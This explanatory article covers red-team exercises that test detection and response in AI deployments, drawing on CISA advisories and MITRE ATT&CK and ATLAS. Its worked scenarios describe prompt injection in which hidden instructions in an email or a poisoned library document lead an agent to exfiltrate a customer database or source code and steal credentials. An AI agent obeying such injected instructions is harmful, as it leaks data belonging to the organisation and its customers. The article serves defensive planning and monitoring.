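# Red-team exercises as tests of detection and response in AI deployments

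## What a detection and response exercise is

A detection and response exercise is a simulated attack that an organisation arranges against its own systems to learn whether its people and tools notice the attack and stop it before it does harm. One group, the red team, carries out the attack, and another group, the defenders, has to catch it as it would a real one. *Red team exercise*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes to assess the security capabilities of "an organization and its systems". The exercise tests the organisation as well as its systems because good software helps little if nobody reads the alerts.

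An AI deployment consists of a model in use, its application, tools, permissions and host machines, and the people who watch it. Many deployments now include agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or reading mail. An attack on an agent can therefore move data or change files as well as produce objectionable text. Published tests of AI systems mostly report whether attacks work, and few report what the defenders saw.

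### Four kinds of test

Several kinds of security test have similar names but differ in what the tester tries to find out and what the tester delivers at the end.

| Test | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which known weaknesses do these systems have? | A list of weaknesses |
| Penetration test | Can an attacker get in, and how far? | A proven path in |
| Model red teaming | Can someone make the model produce output that it should not? | An attack success rate |
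| Adversary emulation | Would the defenders see and stop this kind of attacker, step by step? | A record of what the defenders saw and did |

A vulnerability scan is largely automatic. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, the scanner identifies the operating system and main applications on each machine and matches them against a database of known flaws. Scanners often report flaws that do not exist. They also rate each flaw separately, so minor flaws that together would let an attacker in can still look harmless.

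Penetration testers look for those combinations and exploit a weakness to confirm that it is real. NIST names the defenders' ability to detect and respond as one of four things such a test can help determine. How much the test reveals about that ability depends on who knows about it, because staff who know that a test is under way are more watchful than usual. Organisations test with their IT staff's knowledge more often than without it. NIST's separate catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists red team exercises as an extension of penetration testing that also examines the capability to mount an effective defence.

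In model red teaming, testers send a model many adversarial inputs and count how often it gives a response it should have withheld. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls it a standard metric across the literature, with two warnings. The score may change from one session to the next, so testers should repeat the run and look at the spread. The inputs must also suit the application, because a banking chatbot's score means little if the test questions have nothing to do with banking. The rate also doesn't measure detection. If 7 attempts in 100 succeed, it is 7% whether the operator caught all seven or none.

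Adversary emulation follows the known methods of a real class of attacker from first access to goal. Security teams commonly use the definition from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe emulation as a way to verify that an organisation can detect or block the attacker at every applicable stage. They reserve "red teaming" for an exercise that does not use intelligence about known attackers, in which the team tries to reach its objective undetected to demonstrate the impact of a breach. A team that reaches its goal unseen has proved that a breach is possible, but it may have little to report about which of its steps left a trace. Emulation produces a finding at each step, including those the defenders caught.

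To make this practical, MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* provide sample plans based on public threat reports, including one for the intrusion group APT3. The operator must keep to that group's known behaviour but has some freedom in how to carry out each step. Defenders therefore have to recognise the behaviour, because a rule that only matches one tool's fingerprint is not enough. Public reports cover malware and first entry well, but few explain how attackers string their steps together, so MITRE had to fill that gap in the plans from general red-teaming experience. The gap is presumably wider for attacks on AI agents, which have a much shorter record of real incidents.

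### The chain from action to containment

A detection and response exercise tests five steps, each of which depends on the one before. First, an attacker's action has to leave a record. Security staff call these records telemetry, and in an AI deployment they include prompts, tool calls, process starts and network connections. Second, a rule or statistical model has to pick out the record and raise an alert. Third, a person or automated system has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) does this. Fourth, someone with authority has to decide what to do. Fifth, containment, such as revoking a credential or isolating a machine, has to stop the attack from going further.

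*Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), from the security firm SpecterOps, sets out a similar sequence for conventional networks: collection, detection, triage, investigation and remediation. It is called a funnel because each stage filters out noise, so that analysts can spend their time on the events most likely to be malicious. In an AI deployment, it makes sense to treat the decision as a separate step, because the analyst who recognises an attack may not have the authority to switch off an agent that customers depend on, and finding the person who does can take longer than recognising the attack.

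Because every link depends on the one before, the chance of containment is a product:

P(contained) = P(record) × P(alert, given a record) × P(correct triage, given an alert) × P(decision to act, given correct triage) × P(effective action, given the decision)

If each factor were 0.9, the product would be about 0.59, so a defence that looks sound at every step would still miss about four attacks in ten. If the first factor is zero, the quality of the analysts makes no difference. The time to contain (from the first attack action to effective containment) must also be shorter than the time to objective (from the first attack action to the harm the test is about).

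A missing alert is not always a fault. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that shows a machine's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are, but technicians also run it all the time in their normal work. An alert on every use would overwhelm analysts, so a stored record they can consult later may be enough. An agent that opens a file or searches a mailbox presents the same problem, because it is deployed to do those things.

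Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customers' email and can query the customer database. The red team sends it a message with hidden instructions to copy the database to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attempt to make an AI system obey instructions placed in content it reads. On Monday the agent ignores the instructions. The attack fails, but no rule inspects incoming messages, so nobody learns of the attempt, and the red team can send another forty versions that week at no greater risk. On Thursday one of them works, and the agent starts pulling records. Four minutes later, the unusual number of queries triggers an alert. An analyst opens it at minute nine, the product's owner agrees to suspend the agent at minute fourteen, and an engineer revokes the agent's database credential at minute fifteen. The agent would not have sent the finished copy until minute forty,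 so no data leaves the company.

On Thursday the company protected its customers' data with twenty-five minutes to spare and found out that it was under attack, which it could have found out on Monday. A tester who counts only whether the agent obeyed will still score Monday as a pass and Thursday as a failure.

### Who holds the records

The evidence in this example would be spread across several places, because an AI deployment has layers, and different people, often in different organisations, keep the records of each.

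The relevant records at the model itself are its input text, its output text and the results of any filter that checks either. The application is the software around the model that assembles the prompt, fetches documents and passes the model's requests to tools. Its logs can show which email the agent read and which query it then made. The host machines and the identity system (the accounts and credentials under which the tools run) sit below the application and produce the records that a conventional SOC knows best, such as logins, process starts and network connections. The model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, forms a layer outside the customer's organization. It can see the requests from a customer's account and compare them with traffic from other customers.

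Host and identity records usually go to the organisation's own SOC or to a contracted monitoring firm. Application logs often stay with the product team, or with a software vendor if the company bought the agent ready-made, and the SOC may never receive them. The model provider keeps its own records for as long as its terms and privacy duties allow, and shows the customer part of them. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines has no model provider, so it has to keep the model's records itself or go without.

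Thursday's attack looks fairly ordinary at any single layer. The database log shows a valid account making permitted queries, but not whether a customer's question or an attacker's hidden instruction prompted them. The application log contains the malicious email, but perhaps nobody with security training reads that log. The provider sees a handful of requests in a very large stream. Srivastava and colleagues observe that the security of agents increasingly depends on monitoring their reasoning and actions as well as their outputs. This is difficult when the three are recorded in different logs. The ability to contain the attack is also divided, since the identity team can revoke a credential, the product team can disable a tool, and the provider can suspend an account.

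### How red teaming came to mean testing models

The phrase "red team" is much older than its use for AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions. The paper credits the National Security Agency with the first red teams in computer security, which assessed classified systems in the 1980s. Its history relies on secondary accounts, so the early dates are somewhat uncertain.

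Detection was a central purpose of at least some of this work. In 2010 MITRE opened a research environment on a live part of its own corporate network, where some staff imitated intruders who were already inside while colleagues tried to find them in the data. According to Strom and colleagues, the main measure of success was the question "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" ATT&CK grew out of these exercises as a shared list that attackers could use to write scenarios and defenders could use to measure progress. MITRE (2017) later published a method that uses emulation to choose sensors and to build, test and refine detection rules. Financial regulators have also built related test frameworks.

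The term "red teaming" reached a wide AI audience after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. By then, red teaming a language model mainly meant getting it to say something wrong or harmful, an activity in which defenders have no part. The meaning of "detection" shifts too. In the 2026 review by Srivastava and colleagues, it chiefly means correctly labelling an input or response as benign or as a jailbreak (a successful attempt to get past a model's restrictions), which can happen without anyone at the deploying organisation hearing of it.

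Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in single models, usually after the system has been built. They see red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise about how a whole undertaking could fail under real conditions. Many failures, they argue, arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings, and testing the model alone will not find them. They propose "macro-level" red teaming across seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, alongside "micro-level" red teaming of the model. Parts of the macro-level work are close to a detection exercise. They recommend that designers build in monitoring from the start, that red teams examine the alerting system itself, and that a dedicated team of defenders work with the red teams. They also warn that response procedures written for ordinary IT may fail when it takes specialist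 knowledge to tell a security problem from a fault in the model.

Their complaint extends beyond the absence of defenders to governance, bias and whether a project needs AI at all, so an organisation could follow much of their advice without ever timing a response. They also do not count how many AI exercises test only the model, so their claim about how much the practice has narrowed rests on their reading of the field.

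There is a good case for testing models on their own, and Majumdar and colleagues accept it. Drawing on other researchers' interviews with practitioners, they list three goals for such tests: to find the limits of what a model can do, to generate unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and to discover risks inherent in the model before it goes into use. One could add that a single model may serve thousands of deployments, so if its developer fixes a flaw early, no customer's SOC has to catch it. Model tests are also cheap enough to repeat many times, unlike exercises with live defenders. They can help a team plan such an exercise too, by showing which attacks the model tends to resist, so that the team doesn't spend its time on attempts that fail at the first step.

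Majumdar and colleagues concede that their proposal assumes network security methods carry over to AI systems, and that this may not hold, partly because AI systems behave probabilistically. On a conventional network, a red team can usually repeat a command and get the same result. An AI agent may follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. If it ignores the instruction, the exercise does not test the later steps of the attack.

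## What an exercise shows that a vulnerability scan does not

An organisation that already scans its systems for known weaknesses has to decide whether a detection and response exercise is worth the extra money and staff time. The best public evidence comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose red team attacks other organisations' networks with their agreement and publishes some of the results. The published cases all concern conventional networks, and only some of their lessons apply to AI deployments.

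The most useful case is CISA's advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs" (25 August 2026). It covers two assessments that CISA carried out at the same time, with very different results for the defenders.

### One red team, two organisations

Organisation A is in the government services and facilities sector, and Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that both had asked for the assessment. The red team used nearly identical methods on each, according to *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026). At both organisations it took over the whole Windows domain, the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. It also reached cloud services and what CISA calls sensitive business systems. A tester who checked only whether the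 attack worked would have given both organisations the same score.

At Organisation A, the red team found a web application whose built-in accounts still had default passwords. The accounts let the team send email from an internal address, and its phishing messages gave it access to four workstations, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two configuration errors then gave the team control of the domain, and passwords stored in readable files gave it access to three sensitive systems. The compliance site compliancehub.wiki (2026) reports that the team also moved onto the SOC analysts' own workstations, where it took screenshots and recorded keystrokes. It read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack, and nobody had.

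At Organisation B, three employees opened phishing files. Each file set off a medium-severity alert about a program loading an unexpected component, and the SOC isolated the three workstations in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Isolation cut the command-and-control channel, through which an attacker sends instructions to a compromised machine, and the red team lost its access. Since the alerts were of the same kind, Organisation B would want to know why the response times differed so much before relying on a two-minute response.

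CISA then switched to an assumed breach, a test that starts with the attacker already inside. Staff at Organisation B who knew about the exercise ran the red team's software on an ordinary machine. The team then found a readable password for a service account with rights over a domain controller (a server that runs the domain) and used it to take over the domain. The defenders caught the team twice more. When the team reached a gateway machine next to the industrial control network, a filter on outbound traffic blocked the connection back to the team, and the SOC quarantined the machine. When the team logged in to the management portal of Microsoft's Azure cloud with a stolen account, an automated alert fired and staff blocked the account.

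Organisation B contained the first intrusion quickly but did not stop the second before it reached the domain controller. If CISA had ended the exercise after twenty minutes, Organisation B would have received an excellent result without learning what the red team could reach with that password.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Press accounts differ on what Organisation A's SOC saw. The Hacker News put "One Detected Nothing" in its headline, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, wrote that one organisation did not know of the breach until CISA told it. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the analysts received alerts and didn't act on them.

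According to the advisory, as quoted by compliancehub.wiki, the red team's actions set off EDR alerts of low and medium severity, but the SOC's analysts took no action on them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour. Thousands of false alarms from normal business activity, many rated more severe, had hidden the real alerts.

The analysts did discuss at least one alert, about a server that distributes software to the organisation's computers. In a chat, they could not work out who owned the server or what it was for, and they closed the alert as a false positive.

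At least some of the red team's actions left a record and raised an alert, but the response failed at triage. The headline is accurate only if "detected" means that somebody understood what was happening. CISA also uses the word in that sense when it describes the team as moving through Organisation A "undetected". The distinction matters because an organisation without alerts needs more sensors or better rules, whereas Organisation A needed fewer false alarms and a quick way to find out who owned a server.

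Organisation A, which had several SOCs and several EDR products, also needed its teams to talk to each other. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA found that staff in one SOC could not see another SOC's detection tools and did not communicate with its staff. The SOCs did not communicate with the system owners either. The analysts had no escalation procedure and little authority to act on their own, so even a correct diagnosis might not have led to a response.

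The comparison between the two organisations is informative but not a controlled experiment. Organisation A's employees received phishing messages from a colleague's address, while Organisation B's received them from outside. At Organisation A, the team also used a mapping tool that it had modified to get past the EDR software's signatures, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). These differences might explain why Organisation A's software raised fewer or milder alerts, but not why its analysts did not respond to the alerts they had.

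CISA attributed the gap to people and processes. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that it "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That seems too strong, because Organisation A's separate tools were part of its problem and CISA credited Organisation B with a "mature, proactive security posture". Morin's other explanation, that Organisation B knew what normal activity looked like on its network, is more convincing, because a medium-severity alert only stands out where such alerts are rare.

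### The cloud weakness they shared

Both organisations had left the same gap in their cloud services, involving accounts used by software rather than by people. *Protecting Workload Identities Using Conditional Access Policy in Entra* (Farooque, 2025) defines workload identities as the identities that applications or services use to reach the resources they need. An administrator can set conditions on these identities in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's *Rollout Conditional Access for Workload Identities* lists two options: accept logins only from specified network addresses, or block an application's identity when it looks risky.

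Neither organisation had set conditions of this kind, and CISA's red team has never seen an organisation that has, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). Without such conditions, anyone who obtains an application's credential can use it from anywhere. At Organisation A, the red team impersonated an application in this way to read the SOC's mail. At Organisation B, it was able to log in as the owner of an application that could read and send email for the whole organisation.

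Both organisations also lacked a written procedure for revoking stolen cloud tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user or application logged in. Organisation B lacked one even though it could isolate a laptop in two minutes, so a SOC's speed in one part of an organisation is poor evidence of its speed in another.

### Missed attacks in earlier exercises

In 2022, CISA carried out a red team assessment at a large organisation with several sites. CISA (2023) judged that the organisation had a mature security posture, but its defenders did not detect the red team at any point. The advisory on the assessment, released in February 2023, was the first CISA had published on one of its red team assessments, a spokesperson told The Record (*CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught*).

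During that assessment the team also carried out what CISA calls "measurable events", actions meant to provoke a response from the defenders. When a stealthy team goes unseen, the organisation cannot easily tell whether its defence was weak or the attackers were very good. A deliberately noisy action makes the second explanation much less likely. The team also knows when it acted and what reaction it expected, so even a complete lack of response gives the organisation something specific to investigate. In this case the events did not lead the organisation to detect the red team.

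The same organisation was better at prevention. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time. In 2026 Organisation B was roughly the opposite, with quick detection at the start and weak barriers further in. An organisation therefore cannot infer how well it detects attacks from how well it prevents them, or the reverse.

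A second assessment, part of a series called SILENTSHIELD, began in early 2023 at a federal civilian agency. In these assessments, the red team first imitates a foreign state's hackers for a long period without warning the defenders. CISA (2024) explains that this phase measures potential dwell time, meaning how long an intruder could remain in the network. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during this phase. The team later imitated cruder attackers to draw their attention. Like the measurable events, this change showed how obvious an attacker had to be before anyone reacted. The team then worked with the agency's staff on the weaknesses it had found.

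CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024, AA24-326A) describes an assessment at another critical infrastructure organisation. The red team got in through a web shell left behind after an earlier security assessment. A web shell is a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR, had too little network-level protection and needed to give its staff more training and support. EDR software records only what happens on the machines where it is installed, so an attacker's activity on other machines goes unrecorded unless something else, such as a network sensor, captures it.

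These cases do not give a reliable failure rate, because most of the organisations volunteered and CISA decides which assessments to write up. They do show that a well-run organisation can miss an entire attack and not know that its monitoring has failed.

### What a scan would have reported

The table sorts the main findings from the 2026 assessments of Organisations A and B by whether a thorough vulnerability scan and configuration check could have produced them.

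| Finding | Where | Could a scan or configuration check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords on a web application | A | Yes |
| Ordinary users may add computer accounts to the domain | A (up to 10), B (up to 1,000) | Yes |
| Passwords in readable files | Both | Yes, if it searches the right files |
| No login conditions for applications in the cloud | Both | Yes |
| Real alerts buried under false alarms | A | No |
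| SOCs that cannot see each other's tools | A | No |
| Analysts who cannot find a server's owner | A | No |
| Infected workstations isolated in 2 to 20 minutes | B | No |

The scans would have shown many of the same faults in both organisations. One was the limit on how many computer accounts an ordinary user may add, which was a hundred times higher at Organisation B. Someone who compared the two reports might well have judged B less able to cope with an attack.

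A scanner examines the state of a system, such as its software version or settings, but detection and response happen only when there is something to respond to. A configuration check can confirm that EDR software is installed and that logging is switched on. It can't show whether a particular attack would leave a useful record, how long an alert would go unopened, or who may disconnect a machine. compliancehub.wiki calls Organisation B's two-minute isolation "a delegation achievement, not a tooling one", since an analyst who needs a committee's permission will not act that quickly with any software.

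compliancehub.wiki argues that audits have a similar limit. Organisation A had SOCs, monitoring tools, collected logs and a process for judging alerts, and an auditor who sampled the paperwork would probably have passed them all. The analysts followed that process when they discussed the software server, but reached the wrong conclusion. The site also guesses that Organisation A is the more heavily audited of the two because it works under federal security rules, but CISA has identified the organisation only by sector.

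An organisation can look for most of these problems without a simulated attack, and it should start there because the checks cost very little. A manager can ask who may isolate a machine at two in the morning, look up the owner of each important server and count the alerts that each analyst handles in a shift. If there is no answer, the organisation has found a fault without paying a red team. But a satisfactory answer on paper is weaker evidence than a timed response. The named owner may have changed jobs, and an analyst with authority to isolate a machine may still hesitate to use it. An exercise also raises questions that nobody thought to ask.

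### The case for scanning first

A scan can cover every machine the scanner can reach, while a red team follows one or a few routes and largely ignores everything else. At Organisation A, the team needed only one web application with default passwords, so it had no reason to look for others. In the 2022 assessment, time ran out before the team could reach a final verdict on the organisation's second sensitive system. A red team's report may therefore leave out weaknesses that the team did not need or had no time to find.

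Scans are also cheap and easy to repeat. An organisation can scan, repair a fault and scan again the next day to check the repair. It can't repeat a no-notice exercise in the same way, because after the first one the defenders know what to look for. Organisation B didn't need a red team to find the cloud weaknesses described in the 2026 advisory. For these, compliancehub.wiki recommends ScubaGear, a free CISA tool that checks Microsoft cloud settings against a recommended baseline, and describes running it as the best-spent hour that the advisory suggests.

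Real attackers use scanners too. In one intrusion that CISA investigated, the intruders ran a commercial scanner against an organisation's public mapping server, found a publicly known flaw and later used it to get in. The defenders could have found the flaw first by running a scanner themselves. CISA afterwards traced the intruders' scan in the server's web logs. An organisation could also use a routine scan to test detection by running it from an unfamiliar address without telling the SOC and seeing whether anyone asks about it. This would take little extra work, but it would cover only the earliest stage of an attack.

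Before a red-team exercise, an organisation should run a vulnerability scan and repair what it can. Otherwise the red team may get in through a default password, and its expensive time will have gone on something a scanner would have found. The organisation should then check that the relevant records exist and that someone is assigned to read the alerts. If nobody is, the chance of containment is close to zero and the exercise will only confirm it, although some managers may need that demonstration before they pay for a security operations centre.

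A red-team exercise is worth its cost when an organisation makes decisions based on the belief that it would catch an attack. For example, it may have left a known weakness open because it expected the SOC to notice anyone exploiting it. Organisation A could have reasoned this way before August 2026, and a vulnerability scan would have given it no reason to reconsider.

### What carries over to AI deployments

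The human failures carry over most directly to AI deployments. An analyst who faces thousands of false alarms will miss an alert about an AI agent as easily as one about a server, and OpenAI has had missed alerts. Finding an agent's owner could be harder than finding a server's. Organisation A's analysts got stuck even on a server that ran standard Microsoft software, and an agent that a sales team bought ready-made and connected to the company's mail may not be on any of the SOC's lists. Authority is also likely to be a bigger problem, because isolating a workstation inconveniences only one employee, while shutting down an agent may disrupt many.

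AI deployments share the weakness in machine identities, and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* explicitly links it to AI agents. An agent that reads email usually does so through an application account much like the ones CISA's team exploited. If an attacker steals the account's credential and uses it from another network, a rule that accepts logins only from known addresses will block the attempt. The rule does not stop prompt injection, because the agent makes the request itself from its usual address. Narrow permissions help in both cases because they limit what the account can do, no matter who is directing it.

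Conventional detection is poorly suited to attacks made through language. Organisation B's first alerts came from a standard rule about a program loading an unexpected component, which is the sort of event EDR software is designed to catch. When an agent reads a malicious sentence in an email, no unusual program has to run. The host machine's records may contain nothing odd until the agent acts on the sentence, and even then the action may be one it performs every day. An organisation with the same tools and analysts as Organisation B could respond to a phishing file in two minutes but receive no alert about the malicious sentence. An organisation can therefore learn little about its AI agents from a good result in a conventional exercise. Published exercises on agents, such as Block's Operation Pale Fire, are still rare.

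Variation in model behaviour also weakens comparisons like CISA's. On conventional networks, where attacks are fairly predictable, CISA could attribute most of the gap between its two organisations to the defenders. If a red team sent the same hidden instruction to agents at two companies and only one agent followed it, the companies would have faced different attacks, and the difference in their response times would show very little about their defenders. The red team could repeat the message until both agents followed it. It could also start from an assumed breach and direct each agent's actions itself, so that both sets of defenders have the same events to find.

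## Choosing the attack and listing what should be seen

A red team plans a detection exercise by writing the attack down as a series of steps. For each step, it notes the record the step should leave, who holds it and which alert should fire. The team has to do this before the exercise, because afterwards it is easy to search the logs for anything that looks relevant and count it as a detection.

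### Picking an attacker, a goal and a path

Google's AI red team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want before it works out the steps of the attack (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). The attacker's abilities determine where the attack starts. Someone who can only publish a web page has to wait for an agent to read it, while an employee can type instructions straight into the agent.

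The attack should aim to cause a harm that the organisation cares about and that the agent's permissions make possible. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. A list of what the agent can read, change and send is therefore a better starting point than a collection of clever prompts.

Threat reports leave gaps in the attack path, especially for AI systems. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe real attacks on AI as rare so far, and Google's team also reads academic research to judge which attacks are already practical. A path against an agent will often combine steps that real attackers have taken with steps that only researchers have shown. The plan should label each kind, because an organisation has more reason to pay for a fix when its defenders miss something criminals already do.

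One source of attack paths is MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. MITRE analysed incidents reported by the security community, matched them to known techniques, and published high-risk attack chains with mitigations.

Suppose a company's developers use an internal coding agent. It runs on company-managed virtual machines under the account of the developer who started the task, and it uses a model from an outside provider. The attacker is an outsider who wants the company's private source code and can publish documents and run a server, but has no account at the company. The attacker hides instructions in a public document about a software library the developers use. The agent reads the document, calls a tool, runs a command, contacts the attacker's server, reads a credential and copies the source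 code out.

### Why an attack on an agent needs two catalogues

The red team and the defenders need the same names for these steps. For attacks on computer networks, they can take the names from ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is how the attacker does it, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant (*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, 2026). For example, gaining credentials is a tactic with many techniques. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

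MITRE ATLAS does the same job for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, traces it to a matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and others created in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

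CyberDefenders describes a typical attack as an ordinary intrusion in which the attacker steals a password, moves through the network and then reaches the AI system. The attack on the coding agent runs in the opposite order. It starts with text that the model reads, which ATLAS covers, and moves on to commands, connections and stolen credentials, which ATT&CK describes in much more detail. A plan that used only ATT&CK would start at the third step and leave out the cause of everything that followed, while one that used only ATLAS would include less about the host and network records that a SOC is best at reading.

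*AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which concerns mobile networks that control physical equipment, also combines ATLAS with two parts of ATT&CK because no single matrix covers a whole incident. Its table lists each technique with the telemetry that would reveal it and a possible response, which is close to what an exercise plan needs.

Combining ATT&CK and ATLAS takes some manual work. CyberDefenders says that ATLAS links its shared tactics to their ATT&CK identifiers so that a team can put the two halves of an attack together. Links between individual techniques are sparser. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) covers 333 ATT&CK techniques, but found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for only 33 and had to infer the rest. The division between the catalogues is also changing, because version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-related techniques. For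 an exercise, it matters little which catalogue a step comes from, as long as both sides mean the same thing by its name.

### What ATLAS offers now

CyberDefenders describes ATLAS version 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, which has about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. In August, *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the security monitoring company Expel, gave the same number of techniques but a few more sub-techniques than the May total implies, so MITRE had probably published another release by then. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

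The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. The September 2025 entry in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The percentage of ATLAS that an organisation covers may therefore fall from one year to the next even as its defences improve, so the organisation should record which version it used.

The same release introduced a maturity label for each technique, with three levels of evidence:

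- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the matrix by this label. A team that wants to emulate a known attacker should start with Realized techniques and use the others to fill gaps. But the label applies to individual techniques, so a sequence of Realized techniques may be one that no attacker has followed. The label also doesn't show how often attackers have used a technique.

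Case studies help with the order of steps because each one lists the techniques of a documented attack in sequence. CyberDefenders recounts a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model often enough to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The defenders could have seen the queries and the strange requests, but not the work on the copy if the attacker had done it on an outside machine. A plan should mark such steps as invisible and leave them out of the score.

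The emulation tools are less developed. MITRE maintains Caldera, a program that runs simulated attacks automatically. In early 2023 the ATLAS team released two plugins for it, Arsenal and Almanac, which MITRE (2023) says added ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI. Cunningham and Dotter report newer work on guidance and scripts for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The scripts let the tester swap one model for another. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code and add it to Caldera but had not yet done so. A chatbot scenario also covers only the beginning of the attack on the coding agent, so a red team would have to build or borrow the remaining steps.

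### The list of expected records

The table sets out the plan for the coding agent. It lists techniques from ATLAS but only tactics from ATT&CK, because the exact ATT&CK technique depends on how the red team carries out each step.

| Step | Catalogue entry | Record it should leave | Who holds it | Alert that should fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the poisoned document | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection | The document's text, address and time of reading | Product team | Instructions to the agent in outside text |
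| 2. The agent calls its command tool | ATLAS: AI agent tool invocation | Tool name, arguments and task number | Product team | Tool call that does not fit the task |
| 3. The tool runs a command | ATT&CK: execution | Process start with the full command | SOC | Command unusual for this agent |
| 4. The command contacts an outside server | ATT&CK: command and control | Network connection and destination | SOC | Connection to an address new to the company |
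| 5. The command reads a credential | ATT&CK: credential access | File access, with the process responsible | SOC | Unexpected process opens a credential file |
| 6. The attacker copies source code out | ATT&CK: exfiltration | Repository reads and outbound traffic | Code platform team and SOC | Large transfer to an unknown address |

Steps 2 and 3 leave different records in different places, though they look like one event. The tool call is the model's request, which the application logs, and the process start is what the machine then did. An investigator needs both records to show that the agent, not the developer, started the command.

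ATT&CK helps fill in the last four rows. Version 18 replaced its older detection notes with detection strategies and analytics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes the strategies as high-level approaches to detecting a technique, while the analytics are specific to a platform such as Windows. Version 20 has 1,770 analytics for company networks. It also lists 106 data components, such as "Process Creation" and "File Access", which a planner can copy into the column of expected records.

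For the first two rows, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a starting point in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper that argues for monitoring whole applications as well as models. When an agent retrieves a document, they propose recording its identifier, source, content, how recently it changed, and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text). When a tool returns data, they propose checking for unexpected fields and for text that reads like an instruction.

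That check would be hard to use on a coding agent. Software documentation consists largely of instructions, such as "install this package, then run this command", so an alert on every imperative sentence would fire constantly. Many of the later steps are also ambiguous, because developers routinely run commands and contact new servers. Cunningham (2026) presents MITRE guidance for such ambiguous behaviour, covering the minimum telemetry needed to judge it and a way to score confidence that it is malicious. He suggests that security teams try the guidance on one or two techniques and track false positives, analysts' workload and missed detections. For the coding agent, a sensible alert might require two events together, such as contact with a new outside address followed by access to a credential file.

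### Three measures of coverage

Suppose that the company runs the exercise and gets these results:

| Step | Usable record | Alert | Alert acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Document | No | No | No |
| 2. Tool call | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Command | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Outside server | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Credential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

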